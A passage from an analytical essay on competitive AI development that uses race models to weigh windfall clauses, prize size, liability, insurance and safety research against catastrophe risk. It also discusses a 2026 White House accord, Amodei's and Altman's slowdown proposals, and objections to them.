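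A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate much of any extremely large profit to good causes. Bova and colleagues add one to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and firms consider such a donation a fraction d as bad as a disaster. Less then depends on who wins, and firms behave as if their enmity had been multiplied by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

When five firms know each other's capabilities and d = 0.2, with e = 0.5 and µ = 1 as before, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent without a pledge. It falls to 49 per cent if the firms pledge half the prize and to 30 per cent if they pledge three quarters. A race between two firms without a pledge has a 42 per cent chance of disaster, so the larger pledge reduces the risk more than removing three of the five firms would. The larger pledge also raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.52,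 because disaster becomes much less likely.

The donation applies only if every competitor has signed, so no firm puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first. Once a race is under way, though, whether the leader gains by signing depends on the size of its lead. If it is ahead by 0.4, a pledge of half the prize raises its expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.9. A leader ahead by 0.5 or more is already completely safe and would only lose by signing. Bova and colleagues find that firms would usually still want to join after learning each other's capabilities, but the signature of a leader with a large lead would matter most. A winner might also become powerful enough to break its promise.

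In Gan's calibration, a smaller prize also slows the race. Cutting the prize from three times the value of one firm's business to just that value lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, a slightly larger drop than removing one of the three firms produces. But a windfall clause would have this effect only if the prize was money, so it would do little to discourage a company that wanted to win for power or fame.

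Liability is meant to make a firm take account of the harm it does to others, but it works best for accidents the firm survives. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys the firm's whole business, so a court would have nothing left to take. The law would have to charge for the danger in advance, for example by requiring insurance priced on an assessment of the firm's research. Compulsory insurance would add to the cost of entry, so it could also reduce the number of firms.

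Higher prices for computing make research more expensive, but a firm still gains by finishing first, and others still bear most of the danger. Gan notes that Jensen and colleagues studied compute prices and safety subsidies in 2023. Firms may also respond to better safety research by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if firms kept to their old pace. But the three racing firms would raise the share of computing they use for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability would fall only to 66 per cent.

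### The White House Accord and later proposals

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee also provide oversight. The companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

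Gan argues that the accord will therefore not slow the race. Each company can still choose how much computing power to use for capability research, and a month's lead is worth as much to it as before. Turning the accord into law would make the controls compulsory but would still let each company set its own pace.

This is convincing as an argument about incentives, but it leaves out how companies might respond to what auditors find. A board might stop a training run after an alarming report. Outside auditors could also gain the access and experience that regulators would later need to enforce a speed limit. Gan says that the model does not measure how well the accord's controls would work.

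On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out more ambitious proposals for American legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and independent evaluators inside companies. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the government could also block models it considered unsafe. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

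On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. None of these proposals would cap the number of companies.

The waiting period comes closest to a common rule, since it would bind every American frontier company. But it covers only one way of doing research, and a company could continue with its older models and human researchers during those 60 to 90 days, so the delay to its next model might be much shorter than the wait. The power to block models would work like a licence for each model instead of each company. It would not permanently exclude any company, though one that kept failing the tests would fall behind.

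Anthropic has also acted alone, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. In Gan's calibration, finishing the takeoff period six weeks after two level rivals would lower a firm's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 31 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 per cent if the rivals kept to their pace.

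Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps, partly because they compete for the same recruits. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good practices can spread this way but objects that Anthropic's own racing also encourages others to race.

By early December, Congress had passed none of this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would write rules to suit themselves. According to an Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks argues that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance.

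If Sacks is right, a rule about speed would also limit entry. Congress could reduce this effect by exempting small developers. But safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify, so with the exemption the rule would not cover some of the models they consider dangerous.
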